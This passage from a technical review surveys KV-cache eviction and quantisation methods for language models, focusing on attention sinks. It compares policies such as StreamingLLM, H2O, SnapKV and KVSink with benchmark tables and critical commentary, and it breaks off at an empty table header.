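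StreamingLLM also makes models worse at summarising long documents and answering questions about them. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Llama-2-7B-Chat on six LongBench tasks, against a baseline that gave the model only the first 1,750 and last 1,750 tokens of the document. With a cache of four initial tokens and the 3,496 most recent ones, StreamingLLM did worse than the baseline on all six tasks. On questions about stories, it scored 11.6 against the baseline's 18.7. Keeping 1,750 initial tokens instead of four raised its score to 18.2. Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss to missing information from the start of the prompt.

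Eviction can remove part of a prompt from the cache before the model generates any output, because a long prompt can exceed the memory budget on its own. *Forget Without Compromise* (2026) therefore treats eviction as part of both prefill and decode. If later output depends on a deleted passage, the application has to send that passage again.

### Adoption and later use

Developers adopted the method within weeks. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account of the work by its lead researcher, Intel added StreamingLLM to its Extension for Transformers by October 2023. Hugging Face added a sink cache to its Transformers library that December, and days later another group ran the method on iPhones. In January 2024 NVIDIA added support in TensorRT-LLM, its library for serving models on its own processors. In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss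 models, which have a learned sink built into the architecture.

In June 2025 the maintainers of Transformers, one of these libraries, merged gante's *[generate] move SinkCache to a custom_generate repo* (2025), which moved the already deprecated sink cache to an add-on repository. The code remains available there, and Hugging Face's *sink_cache* warns that the model can no longer generate text that depends on discarded context.

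A sliding-window setting in serving software may not include sinks. NVIDIA's *Long Sequences*, a guide to TensorRT LLM, describes a circular buffer that stores only the last N tokens and does not mention keeping the first ones. A buffer that works as described is a plain window, so a model that learned to rely on its first token risks collapse. Operators should check which tokens the software keeps.

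StreamingLLM now often serves as a baseline for newer policies. Jin (2026), in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, tested it on AIME, a mathematics competition for which models write long chains of reasoning. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, StreamingLLM scored about 11% on the 2024 problems and 12% on the 2025 problems, while a full cache gave 14.4% and 17.1%. Jin's method, which trains a model to mark reasoning steps it no longer needs, reached 20.8% and 19.2% with a slightly smaller cache. That model was also trained with reinforcement learning, unlike the full-cache baseline, so part of its lead may come from the training rather than better eviction.

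Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, make a stronger case for the method as a practical tool. They compared it with linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary and usually requires further training. Their 64-token window includes the four sinks, which leaves room for only 60 recent tokens. The 11 models still retained on average 99.0% of their full-attention score across six short benchmarks, and 93.2% on the hardest of these, the general-knowledge test MMLU. The results for QwQ-32B look wrong, because its scores with the window are identical to its full-attention scores on all six benchmarks, although the same window cut its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 74.0% to 0.1%. The overall finding stands without that model, as average retention on MMLU is then 92.5%.

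The short benchmarks ask the model to choose between given answers, which requires little memory. Results are very different when it has to write out a solution, as in the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, or find and combine details in a long text, as in RULER:

| Test and model | Full attention | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 41.9 | 49.2 |
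| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
| RULER, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 | 2.2 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| RULER, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 98.6 | 4.0 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 22.7 |

The columns on the right give the window size in tokens, and the scores are percentages. On GSM8K, a window of 512 tokens restores nearly all of Llama's score but little more than half of Qwen's. On RULER, both models lose about three quarters of their score even with the largest window. They score almost perfectly on these texts with full attention, so unfamiliar positions cannot be the cause of the loss.

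Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues recommend a window with sinks when memory use must be small and fixed. Their results favour it over most of the linear-attention conversions they tested, particularly on long texts, where the 512-token window had the best average for every model. They did not compare it with policies that choose tokens by their importance. StreamingLLM evicts tokens regardless of their content, so it drops even a password or a deadline once 1,020 newer tokens have arrived.

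## Choosing which tokens to evict, and why keeping the sink is not enough

Most eviction policies try to predict which tokens the model will need later, and keep those. They score each token by the attention it receives, the length of its key, or the kind of head that reads it. Few contain a rule about sinks, but the sink usually survives because the properties that make a token a sink also give it a high score. Other tokens that the model depends on lack these properties, so they are less protected from eviction.

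### Ranking tokens by attention

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found in *H2O* that attention in OPT language models is very uneven. In almost every layer, over 95% of the weights were less than a hundredth of the largest weight for the same query. A few tokens, called "heavy hitters", received most of the total attention, and accuracy dropped drastically without them. The H2O policy therefore keeps a running total of the attention each cached token receives. At each decode step, it evicts the token with the lowest total outside a window of recent tokens, which it always keeps.

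Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, proposed a simpler policy called TOVA. It evicts the token that receives the least attention from the current query, averaged over the heads of a layer, and has no fixed window. A small invented example shows the difference. Each row gives the attention weights of one query:

| Query from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
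|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.00 | | | |
| Token 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | | |
| Token 3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | |
| Token 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If the cache has room for three tokens and token 4 counts as recent, H2O evicts token 3, which has the lowest total attention among the other tokens. TOVA uses only the last query's attention and evicts token 2. Both keep token 1, the sink, although neither has a rule that protects it.

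H2O would favour early tokens even in a model without sinks, because they have had more time to collect attention. Suppose every query spreads its attention evenly. Token j in a text of t tokens then has a total of

1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/t ≈ ln(t/j)

In a text of 1,000 tokens, this comes to about 7.5 for the first token, 0.7 for token 500 and 0.01 for token 991. Without the window, H2O would tend to evict the newest tokens first.

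TOVA does not have this bias, so it is a better test of whether the sink is worth keeping. With Llama-2-7B, Oren and colleagues found that TOVA kept the first token to the end of the text at every cache size, but dropped the tokens just after it far sooner. Punctuation and possessive endings also lasted unusually long. With 512 of 4,096 tokens in the cache, perplexity on books was within 0.4 of the full-cache result. Question answering on scientific papers needed half the cache to score within one point of the full-cache result.

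SnapKV, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *SnapKV*, compresses the prompt once, before the model starts its reply. It works on each head separately:

1. It takes the last few tokens of the prompt as an observation window.
2. For every earlier token, it adds up the attention that the window's queries give it.
3. It pools these totals over neighbouring tokens, so that a token next to a high-scoring one also scores well.
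4. It keeps the tokens with the highest pooled scores, plus the whole window.

The third step, pooling, prevents the policy from keeping only fragments. Without it, the model might retrieve the country code of a phone number and make up the rest. The policy always keeps the window, but it keeps the sink only if the sink ranks high enough. In that case, pooling over five positions, the largest width in the paper's retrieval test, would probably keep the next two tokens as well. In that test, a model with a 1,024-token prompt cache found a sentence hidden in documents of up to 140,000 tokens, and did only slightly worse up to 380,000.

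Li, Huang and colleagues also found that different questions about the same document make different tokens important. A cache that SnapKV has compressed for one question may therefore work poorly for the next.

### Ranking by key length and splitting the heads

In *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024) noticed that tokens with short keys tend to receive a lot of attention, and proposed K-Norm, which keeps the tokens with the shortest keys. K-Norm doesn't use attention weights, so it suits fast attention software that never stores the full table of them. The BOS token and full stops survive because their keys are particularly short, in line with the short first-token key that Gu and colleagues measured. If a model's sink had a long key, this rule would evict it.

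K-Norm left perplexity unchanged when it kept 50% of the KV cache. When it kept 10%, a Llama-2 model adapted to long texts still found every passkey hidden in a long text. The model found none when the keys with the largest norms were kept instead. By default, K-Norm leaves the first two layers uncompressed because key norm predicts attention poorly there.

DuoAttention sorts heads instead of tokens. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, define a retrieval head as one that changes the model's output significantly when it can read only sinks and recent tokens. All other heads are streaming heads. To tell them apart, the researchers give each key-value head a gate a, which starts at 1, and compute its output as

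a × (attention to all tokens) + (1 − a) × (attention to sinks and recent tokens)

They then train the gates while the model's weights stay fixed. The model reads a long text containing ten random 32-word passkeys and has to recall them. The training loss is the squared difference between its final hidden states and the full-attention model's on the passkeys, plus 0.05 times the sum of all gates. The second term pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate stays high only if its head's attention to distant tokens lowers the first term. After training, heads with gates above a threshold are fixed as retrieval heads and the rest as streaming heads.

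Retrieval heads keep every token, and streaming heads keep the first and most recent ones, so every head always keeps the sinks. The long-text tests treated 25% of the heads in a Llama-2-7B model and 50% in a Llama-3-8B model as retrieval heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, half the heads need 8 GiB for a full-length conversation, while the other half, with 64 initial and 256 recent tokens each, need only 20 MiB. The saving is therefore only about half, much less than the policies above aim for. *ZigzagAttention* (2025) points out that a layer can contain both kinds of head, in which case it needs two caches of different lengths.

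| Policy | What it ranks by | What it keeps by rule | How the sink survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Position | First four and recent tokens | By rule |
| H2O | Total attention so far | Recent tokens | By accident, through its high total |
| TOVA | Attention from the current query | Nothing | By accident, through its high weight |
| SnapKV | Attention from the end of the prompt | The end of the prompt | By accident, through its high weight |
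| K-Norm | Key length | First two layers | By accident, through its short key |
| DuoAttention | Type of head | First and recent tokens in every head | By rule |

Eviction can also remove far more of one instruction than of another, particularly under StreamingLLM and SnapKV, as Chen, Geh and colleagues (2026) show in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*.

### Seven policies with one shared budget

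Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, compared seven policies under the same conditions. After the model processes the whole prompt, the policy cuts the cache to a fixed capacity, then does so again after every eight generated tokens. In the basic version of the test, all heads share one ranking, so the policy keeps or evicts each token for all heads at once.

Four of the policies are simplified versions of H2O, SnapKV, Ada-KV and QUEST. The original Ada-KV gives each head its own budget, while QUEST ranks tokens by their relevance to the current query. The fifth, a StreamingLLM-style policy, keeps four sinks and a recent window. The sixth, LRU, evicts the least recently used token, and the last evicts tokens at random.

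The models answered 162 questions about passages from the LongBench collection, with prompts cut to at most 1,920 tokens. Garcia scored the answers by F1, which measures how far their words overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-3B with a capacity of 256 tokens, or 13% retention:

| Policy | No added protection | 10% of the cache reserved at each end |
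|---|---|---|
| LRU | 0.011 | 0.282 |
| H2O | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| SnapKV | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| Ada-KV | 0.005 | 0.290 |
| QUEST | 0.008 | 0.290 |
| StreamingLLM-style | 0.027 | 0.184 |
| Random | 0.027 | 0.250 |
| No eviction (reference) | 0.315 | |

Without protection, the model mostly repeated itself. Under LRU, 95.3% of its four-token sequences were repetitions, compared with 0.1% under protection. A larger cache of 512 tokens did not help LRU, which scored 0.010.

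Garcia's remedy exempts the first and last 10% of the cache from eviction. At a capacity of 256, this protects 26 tokens at each end and leaves 204 places for the policy to fill. The first 26 cover the BOS token, the markers around the system prompt, a short system instruction and about ten tokens of the passage, while the last 26 cover the end of the question and the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. As the model generates text, the protected span at the end moves forward to cover the newest tokens.

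LRU recovered between 69% and 90% of the reference score on seven models:

| Model | Reference | LRU | LRU with protection | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.304 | 0.012 | 0.241 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.315 | 0.011 | 0.282 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.010 | 0.279 | 89% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.179 | 0.029 | 0.141 | 79% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.223 | 0.017 | 0.153 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.234 | 0.048 | 0.188 | 80% |
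| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.340 | 0.190 | 0.261 | 77% |

Qwen3.5-27B lost much less without protection because three quarters of its layers use linear attention, and eviction does not affect those layers' memory. On the other six models, no unprotected policy scored above 0.064. That score, from H2O on Phi-3.5-mini, is 36% of the model's reference score, while the best unprotected score on Qwen2.5-3B is only 12% of its reference. Garcia's description of the unprotected scores as near zero therefore fits some models better than others.

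### Why the sink survives and the tokens around it do not

An attention-based policy should keep the start of the prompt if the start receives a lot of attention. Garcia measured this attention in Qwen2.5-3B on 30 prompts. The first token received about 75% of all attention to the prefix, 123 times what it would get if attention were spread evenly. The other boundary tokens received on average only 0.41 times their even share. These figures are consistent with Garcia's count of about 100 such tokens, since 123 / (123 + 100 × 0.41) = 0.75.

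A policy that ranks tokens by attention will therefore keep the first token but rank most other boundary tokens below an average word of the passage. Yet these tokens indicate the model's task and whose turn it is to speak. They may matter only at a few moments, such as the start of the reply, and totalling or averaging attention over many queries hides that.

Garcia did not record which tokens each policy evicted, so this explanation is partly inferred. Tests that protected different parts of the cache, using LRU on Qwen2.5-3B, provide more direct evidence. Protecting 52 tokens at the start recovered 55.6% of the reference score, and protecting 52 at the end recovered 60.6%. Splitting the 52 between both ends recovered 89.8%. The 52 tokens at the start include the sink and the opening instruction, so keeping both still leaves the model far short of the reference score.

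The number of protected tokens matters less once both ends have some. Reserving 5% at each end, or 13 tokens, recovered 78% of the reference score, and going beyond 10% brought no significant gain.

### How a fluent policy can fail to answer questions

The StreamingLLM-style policy scored only 0.027 even though it kept its four sinks. Xiao, Tian and colleagues found that the same rule kept perplexity stable over four million tokens, but perplexity measures something different from that score.

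A model usually needs only recent text to reach low perplexity on a book, and a poor prediction does not affect the next one because the model then receives the book's actual next word. In Garcia's test, the model has to use an instruction and a passage that are mostly outside the window, and to continue from its own output. If it starts to repeat itself, the repetition becomes part of its context. The sinks keep attention weights close to normal in both cases, but they contain no information about the task.

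Xiao, Tang and colleagues found a similar contrast with Llama-3-70B, using half the full cache for each policy. MMLU asks for one of four given answers, MBPP asks for a short program, and MT-Bench rates replies in a chat from 1 to 10:

| Policy | MMLU | MBPP | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 79.38% | 47.85% | 8.93 |
| H2O | 79.26% | 32.12% | 7.16 |
| TOVA | 79.15% | 36.09% | 7.96 |
| StreamingLLM | 77.46% | 5.57% | 5.41 |
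| DuoAttention | 79.35% | 47.09% | 9.14 |

StreamingLLM lost less than two points on MMLU but nearly its entire score on MBPP. This result, from a much larger model and with a larger share of the cache, supports Garcia's.

Protection raised the StreamingLLM-style policy only to 0.184 in Garcia's test, while random eviction reached 0.250. The fixed window drops the middle of the passage, whereas random eviction leaves tokens scattered throughout it. Even so, it is surprising that keeping a random ninth or so of the passage recovers 79.5% of the reference score. This is probably because the model reads both the passage and the question before any eviction, so the question's tokens have already attended to the passage and their keys and values can carry part of the answer. In StreamEval, where the model scored zero on evicted facts, the question arrived after the fact had left the window.

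The rise from 0.027 to 0.184 is hard to explain. With a capacity of 256, the StreamingLLM-style policy should already hold the last 252 tokens of the prompt, including the question, so the guard at the end should add nothing at first. The guard at the start adds only 22 tokens to the four sinks. Either those 22 tokens account for the whole rise, or Garcia's window does not work quite as described. The experiment is therefore better evidence that four sinks are not enough for this task than of how badly StreamingLLM does at it.

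### What the published code protects

Garcia inspected the published code of H2O, SnapKV, Ada-KV and QUEST to check whether the weakness exists outside the test. All four keep a window of recent tokens, but none exempts the first token by position, so that token survives only through its score. Garcia also found that the serving program vLLM evicts no tokens by default.

Garcia concludes that the weakness is real in published code. The audit supports this for the start of the prompt, but much less for the end, because the published versions keep a recent window. As Garcia acknowledges, that window normally contains the question, so it provides part of the protection that the tested versions lack. Garcia also tested what the paper calls a faithful H2O, which scored 0.038 without protection. That version ranks tokens only by accumulated attention and has no recent window, so it is not faithful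 to the published code on this point.

The runs that protected only the end match the published policies more closely. They recovered 58% to 61% of the reference score, depending on the number of protected tokens. This suggests that also protecting the start could clearly improve a policy that already keeps recent tokens, but not by the 25-fold seen with LRU on Qwen2.5-3B.

### Longer prompts and better scoring

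Garcia's main tests used prompts of about 1,900 tokens and models with at most 27 billion parameters, most of them far smaller. Replies were limited to 128 tokens. Operators compress caches mainly for much longer texts, where the evidence is thinner and less uniform:

| Prompt length and model | Retention | LRU | LRU with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5% | 52.7% | 85.0% |
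| 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5% | 4.6% | 62.8% |
| 64,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 34.7% | 39.8% |

The last two columns give the share of the full-cache score. At 64,000 tokens, where the task was to find one fact in the text, protection added only five percentage points. Protected LRU found facts near the start as well as the full cache did (0.297 against 0.293), but scored only 0.024 for facts in the middle and 0.015 for those near the end. The protection covers only ten per cent of the cache at each end, so it cannot preserve facts that lie elsewhere.

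Even without protection, LRU scored 0.286 for facts near the start of the prompt and 0.007 for facts near the end. A policy that keeps recent tokens should score higher near the end, so LRU was evidently not keeping the end of the prompt in this test. If it also failed to keep the end of the shorter prompts, the unprotected baseline for those prompts was unusually weak.

With protection, the simplified scoring rules gave almost the same results on short prompts, and Garcia concludes that scoring is secondary. This holds for rules that apply one ranking to all heads. But when Garcia let each head choose its own tokens, as the original Ada-KV does, Mistral-7B reached 95% of its reference score, up from 80% under protected LRU.

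The choice of tokens mattered more at 64,000 tokens. Gemma-3-4B scored 0.803 with a full cache. At 6.3% retention, it scored 0.803 with the per-head version of Ada-KV but 0.273 with protected LRU, so protection without good scoring lost two thirds of the full-cache score. Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini could hardly do the task even with a full cache, so their results are little evidence about eviction. Garcia argues, correctly, that better scoring only recovers an ability the model already has, but that is also what an operator wants from an eviction policy.

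Code generation and multi-turn conversations remain untested. Each turn has its own opening and closing markers, and protecting only the tokens at the two ends of the cache leaves most of these markers open to eviction.

### Hallucination near 10% retention

Eviction can also remove the tokens that contain the answer to a later question. Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied this in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote or generated passages about invented people, places and organisations so that the models could not know the answers from training. In the main setting, the policy compresses only the passage, before the model sees the question, so it cannot know which facts will be needed.

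All five models hallucinated much more often when retention fell to about 10%. The researchers explain this with a quantity they call the Global Eviction Ratio:

GER = answer tokens that no head has kept / all answer tokens

A fact remains accessible as long as at least one head keeps its token. If each of k heads keeps a token independently with probability p, the probability that all of them lose it is (1 − p)^k. For eight heads, this is 0.4% at 50% retention, 17% at 20% and 43% at 10%. Retention is not independent across real heads, but the formula shows how steadily shrinking the cache can cause a sudden rise in lost facts. In the experiments, GER correlated strongly with the hallucination rate.

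Some answers were wrong even though the necessary tokens were still in the cache. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues suggest that this happens when many heads concentrate on the same few tokens. If eviction removes those tokens, the heads have to redirect their attention together and may miss the necessary tokens that remain. This second mechanism has less direct support than the first.

The experiments did not test retention below 10%, so they cannot show whether hallucination levels off or keeps rising below that point, and 10% is not a general safety limit. The passages were also short. One set averaged 32 words, and 10% retention leaves only about four tokens of a passage that length. As retention decreased, accuracy began to fall much earlier than hallucination began to rise. On that same set, the Llama and Qwen models stayed above 90% F1 only down to about 60% retention.

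Garcia's guards would not prevent these errors, because the missing tokens come from the body of the text. A cache can keep the sink, the instructions and the whole question but still lack the fact needed to answer it.

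## Quantising the cache without damaging the sinks

Quantisation keeps every token in the cache, so it cannot lose a sink as eviction can, but it can still do harm in two ways. Sinks have unusually small keys and values, which can force coarser rounding on the tokens that share a scale with them. An error in a sink's own key also changes the attention weights of every later token.

### Scales and groups

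Uniform quantisation moves each number in a group to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. If m and M are the smallest and largest numbers in the group and b is the number of bits, then

Δ = (M − m) / (2^b − 1)

c = round((x − m) / Δ)

x̂ = m + Δ c

For each entry x, the cache stores a whole number c between 0 and 2^b − 1. It stores m and Δ once for the whole group. When the model reads the cache, it uses x̂ in place of x. *RoLaQ* (Ji, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as its simplest baseline. The rounding error is at most half the step Δ. A single extreme number makes Δ larger, which increases the possible error for every other number in its group.

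The keys of one head form a table with a row for each token and a column for each channel. Per-token quantisation groups numbers from the same row, and per-channel quantisation groups numbers from the same column. In *KVQuant*, Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that a few key channels have much larger numbers than the rest, whatever the token, while values have no such fixed pattern, so they quantise keys per channel and values per token. With LLaMA-7B at 3 bits, this lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 3.82.

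Dynamic scaling computes m and M from the numbers in the cache. Static scaling fixes them in advance from sample texts, a step called calibration, and clips any later number that falls outside the range. Dynamic scaling is awkward for per-channel keys because each new token adds a number to every channel and may change each channel's range. Hooper and colleagues therefore calibrate their key scales.

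### How a small key coarsens the grid

Suppose the ordinary keys in one channel lie between 3 and 5, and the sink's key in that channel is 0.1. With 2 bits, the grid has four points:

| Group | Range | Step | Grid points | A key of 4.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sink | 3 to 5 | 0.67 | 3, 3.67, 4.33, 5 | 4.33 |
| With the sink | 0.1 to 5 | 1.63 | 0.1, 1.73, 3.37, 5 | 3.37 |

Including the sink leaves only two useful points for the ordinary keys. If those keys are spread evenly between 3 and 5, their mean squared error becomes about five times as large. The effect depends on the ordinary keys being well away from zero. In a channel where they run from −2 to 2, a sink key of 0.1 would not change the range.

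With static scaling, the software has to leave the sink out of both calibration and quantisation. If it leaves the sink out of calibration but still quantises it with the resulting range of 3 to 5, it clips the sink's value of 0.1 up to 3.

Su and Yuan (2025), in *KVSink*, measured these effects in Llama-2-7B, using groups of 16 numbers. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 100:

| Scaling | 4 bits, all tokens | 4 bits, no sinks | 2 bits, all tokens | 2 bits, no sinks |
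|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, per-token keys | 1.30 | 1.38 | 27.58 | 29.32 |
| Dynamic, per-token values | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Dynamic, per-channel keys | 0.28 | 0.26 | 7.05 | 6.52 |
| Static, per-token keys | 86.73 | 16.39 | 107.36 | 46.14 |
| Static, per-token values | 9.75 | 3.10 | 11.30 | 6.35 |
| Static, per-channel keys | 9.02 | 5.17 | 15.83 | 11.44 |

For dynamic scaling, "no sinks" means the groups that contain no sink. For static scaling, it means Su and Yuan excluded the sinks from both calibration and quantisation.

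Dynamic per-token scaling protects ordinary tokens completely, because a sink never shares a group with another token. With dynamic per-channel scaling, groups that contain a sink have errors 16% to 29% larger than other groups. This matters little in a long text, where almost no group contains a sink. The effect is more visible in the table because the test text must have been very short. The errors for per-token keys are consistent with each other only if about 6% of the tokens were sinks.

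Static scaling spreads the damage to all groups because they share the calibrated range. Leaving out the sinks cuts the error by up to 81% for per-token keys and 68% for per-token values. More bits do not solve the problem. Going from 2 to 4 bits makes the step five times smaller, which should cut the squared error about 25-fold. The error falls 21-fold with dynamic per-token keys but only 19% with static ones, so most of the static error comes from a range that fits the numbers badly. The small size of sink entries may not fully explain the poor fit, since a small number widens a range only if the others all lie on one side of zero.

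### An error that reaches every later token

Rounding also changes the sink's own key, and the softmax formula gives the consequences. Suppose a sink has weight p and the rounding error shifts its score by δ. Every other token's weight is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − p + p e^δ)

With p = 0.8, a shift of −1 doubles all the other weights, and a shift of +1 reduces them to 42% of their correct size. For an ordinary token with a weight of 0.001, a shift of −1 changes the other weights by less than 0.1%. Evicting the sink is the extreme case, where δ goes to minus infinity and the factor becomes 1 / (1 − p).

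A quantisation error in the sink's key stays in the cache, so it affects every later decode step. It is also unlikely to average out, because most queries in a sink head point in nearly the same direction and the error shifts most of their scores the same way. An error in the sink's value adds p times that error to the head's output for each later token, where p is the token's attention weight on the sink.

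Su and Yuan found that quantisation in Llama-2-7B disturbed both the attention weights and the nearly constant vector that sinks add to a head's output, and that the disturbance grew as the number of bits fell. The average error of a cache is a poor guide to this damage. With dynamic per-token scaling at 4 bits, the error in a sink's key is about a twentieth of the error in an ordinary key, but it can affect the output far more.

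### From the first token to detected sinks

Hooper and colleagues used the simplest form of sink protection, keeping the first token in 16 bits and ignoring it during calibration. This consistently improved perplexity, most clearly at 2 bits and when they did not also store other extreme values at full precision.

*IntactKV* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead computes the sink's entries in advance with the original, unquantised model. The quantised model loads these exact entries and adds the rest of the cache after them. For a base model, the stored part is only the BOS token. For a chat model, it can be the whole system prompt, which also covers any later sinks in it. The entries must start at the first token and have no gaps, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. For Vicuna-v1.5-7B, a chat model with a 34-token system prompt, the stored entries take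 up 0.13% as much memory as the model's weights.

The method also corrects errors caused by quantising a model's weights, and Liu and colleagues mostly tested it on models with quantised weights. With the weights of LLaMA-7B rounded to 3 bits, exact entries for the BOS token improved perplexity on web text from 9.15 to 8.52, compared with 7.36 for the original model. With OmniQuant, a more careful way of quantising weights, the gain was only 0.01.

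Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a head's output:

‖Δh‖ ≤ C₁AB + C₂A + C₃B

Here A is the largest error in any token's key, B is the combined error in all the values, and the C's do not depend on the errors. Keeping the sink entries exact reduces B, and also reduces A if a sink had the largest key error. But the bound contains no attention weights, so it is the same for a sink as for any other token and does not show why sinks matter more. The measurements are better evidence that they do, because the error in the attention output fell most when the exact entries began to include a sink.

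Sinks later in the text need a different approach, because their positions are not known in advance. Fast attention software does not expose the attention weights, so *RotateKV* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses massive activations to identify these sinks instead. It keeps those tokens at full precision and quantises the rest.

Sink protection accounted for only a small part of RotateKV's improvement. The method also rotates the keys, multiplying them by a matrix that spreads an unusually large channel over many others. Applying the same rotation to the queries leaves every dot product unchanged. With Llama-2-13B at 2 bits, a simple version of the rotation gave a perplexity of 6.96. A better rotation reduced it to 5.67, sink protection to 5.52, and adapting the rotation to the model's large channels to 4.84, compared with 4.57 for the 16-bit cache.

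KVSink simplifies the search for sinks. Massive activations first appear at a known layer and in known channels, so KVSink checks a single channel at that layer, once, during prefill. It then protects the tokens with the largest values in that channel. This method will miss sinks that first appear during decode or form without massive activations.

The choice of which tokens to protect can greatly affect perplexity. Su and Yuan tested Llama-2-70B with its KV cache quantised to 4 bits using static per-token scaling. Perplexity was 59.5 when they protected the first five tokens, but within 2.5 of the 16-bit cache's perplexity when they protected five tokens chosen by KVSink.

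They also added KVSink to the 2-bit version of KVQuant, which already protects the first token. The percentages in the table are the share of extreme numbers that KVQuant stores separately in 16 bits, and the figures are perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Cache | Average bits | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 5.12 | 4.57 | 5.75 | 6.75 |
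| KVQuant | 2–2.02 | 7.46 | 16.26 | 7.31 | 9.75 |
| KVQuant with KVSink | 2–2.02 | 6.52 | 5.10 | 6.77 | 8.83 |
| KVQuant, 0.1% | 2.04–2.06 | 5.73 | 5.00 | 6.84 | 8.80 |
| KVQuant, 0.1%, with KVSink | 2.04–2.06 | 5.60 | 4.85 | 6.56 | 8.25 |
| KVQuant, 1% | 2.32–2.35 | 5.53 | 4.80 | 6.37 | 7.58 |
| KVQuant, 1%, with KVSink | 2.32–2.35 | 5.44 | 4.71 | 6.22 | 7.47 |

KVSink improves every result, but the fall from 16.26 to 5.10 for Llama-2-13B is unusually large. It is also puzzling, because Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only on that model's first token, which KVQuant already protects. Part of the gain may come simply from protecting five tokens instead of one. Having KVQuant store 0.1% of the numbers separately helps this model slightly more than KVSink does, and using KVSink as well improves the result by only another 0.15.

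### When protection matters

Newer tests suggest that sink protection matters mainly at 2 bits. Lee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *SOLOQ*, tested it on two block-diffusion models, which fill in a block of several tokens over repeated passes and then add the finished block to the KV cache. The weights and the models' intermediate results were in 4 bits throughout. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, in per cent:

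| Model | Cache | Sink quantised | Sink at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 4 bits | 79.98 | 80.59 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 2 bits | 50.57 | 55.80 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion | 4 bits | 91.28 | 90.98 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion | 2 bits | 72.93 | 82.94 |

Protecting the sinks made no clear difference at 4 bits, but added five and ten points at 2 bits. The 2-bit gains on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, were only 1.3 and 1.5 points. The sink in Fast-dLLM v2 is the third token, so a policy that protects only the first token would leave the sink unprotected.

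These results do not establish that 4-bit quantisation is safe in general, because Lee and colleagues scale keys per channel and do not rely on calibration data, whereas the Llama-2-70B model that performed so badly at 4 bits used static scaling.

The quality of the quantisation method matters too, as Ji and colleagues found with 2-bit caches. They studied models with multi-head latent attention, in which all heads derive their keys and values from one short vector per token. Their method, RoLaQ, learns a rotation and a rounding range for each layer. They compared it with plain rounding, both with the whole cache in 2 bits and with the first 4 and the latest 16 tokens in 16 bits. The figures are average accuracies on six benchmarks, in per cent:

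| Cache | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Moonlight-16B-A3B | MiniCPM3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 49.4 | 64.7 | 62.6 |
| Plain rounding | 27.4 | 46.4 | 38.6 |
| Plain rounding, 20 protected tokens | 36.4 | 58.8 | 56.6 |
| RoLaQ | 46.7 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| RoLaQ, 20 protected tokens | 47.7 | 62.3 | 61.4 |

Protecting sinks and recent tokens adds 9 to 18 points to plain rounding but only 1 to 2 points to RoLaQ, so good quantisation removes most of the need for protection. Ji and colleagues protected the two groups together, so the sinks' share of the gain is unknown. With 4 sinks and only 8 recent tokens protected, RoLaQ did better on all three models than the strongest competing method did with 4 sinks and 16 recent tokens.

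### A 4-bit recipe with four protected sinks

In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang (2026) tests sink protection as one step in a complete quantisation method. Zhang built a vLLM plugin for Nvidia's Hopper processors, such as the H100, that stores keys and values as 4-bit floating-point numbers. The values this format can represent are unevenly spaced, and every 16 numbers share a scale. Including the scales, the cache uses 4.5 bits per number.

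The recipe also subtracts the average key, μ, from every key before quantisation. This lowers all the scores for a query q by the same amount, q · μ / √d, so the softmax output stays the same and the subtraction loses no accuracy. The quantisation grid then no longer has to cover the large constant part of the keys.

Zhang added the steps one at a time and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). This is zero when the compressed model predicts exactly the same probabilities as the original, and it grows as they move apart:

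| Cache | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
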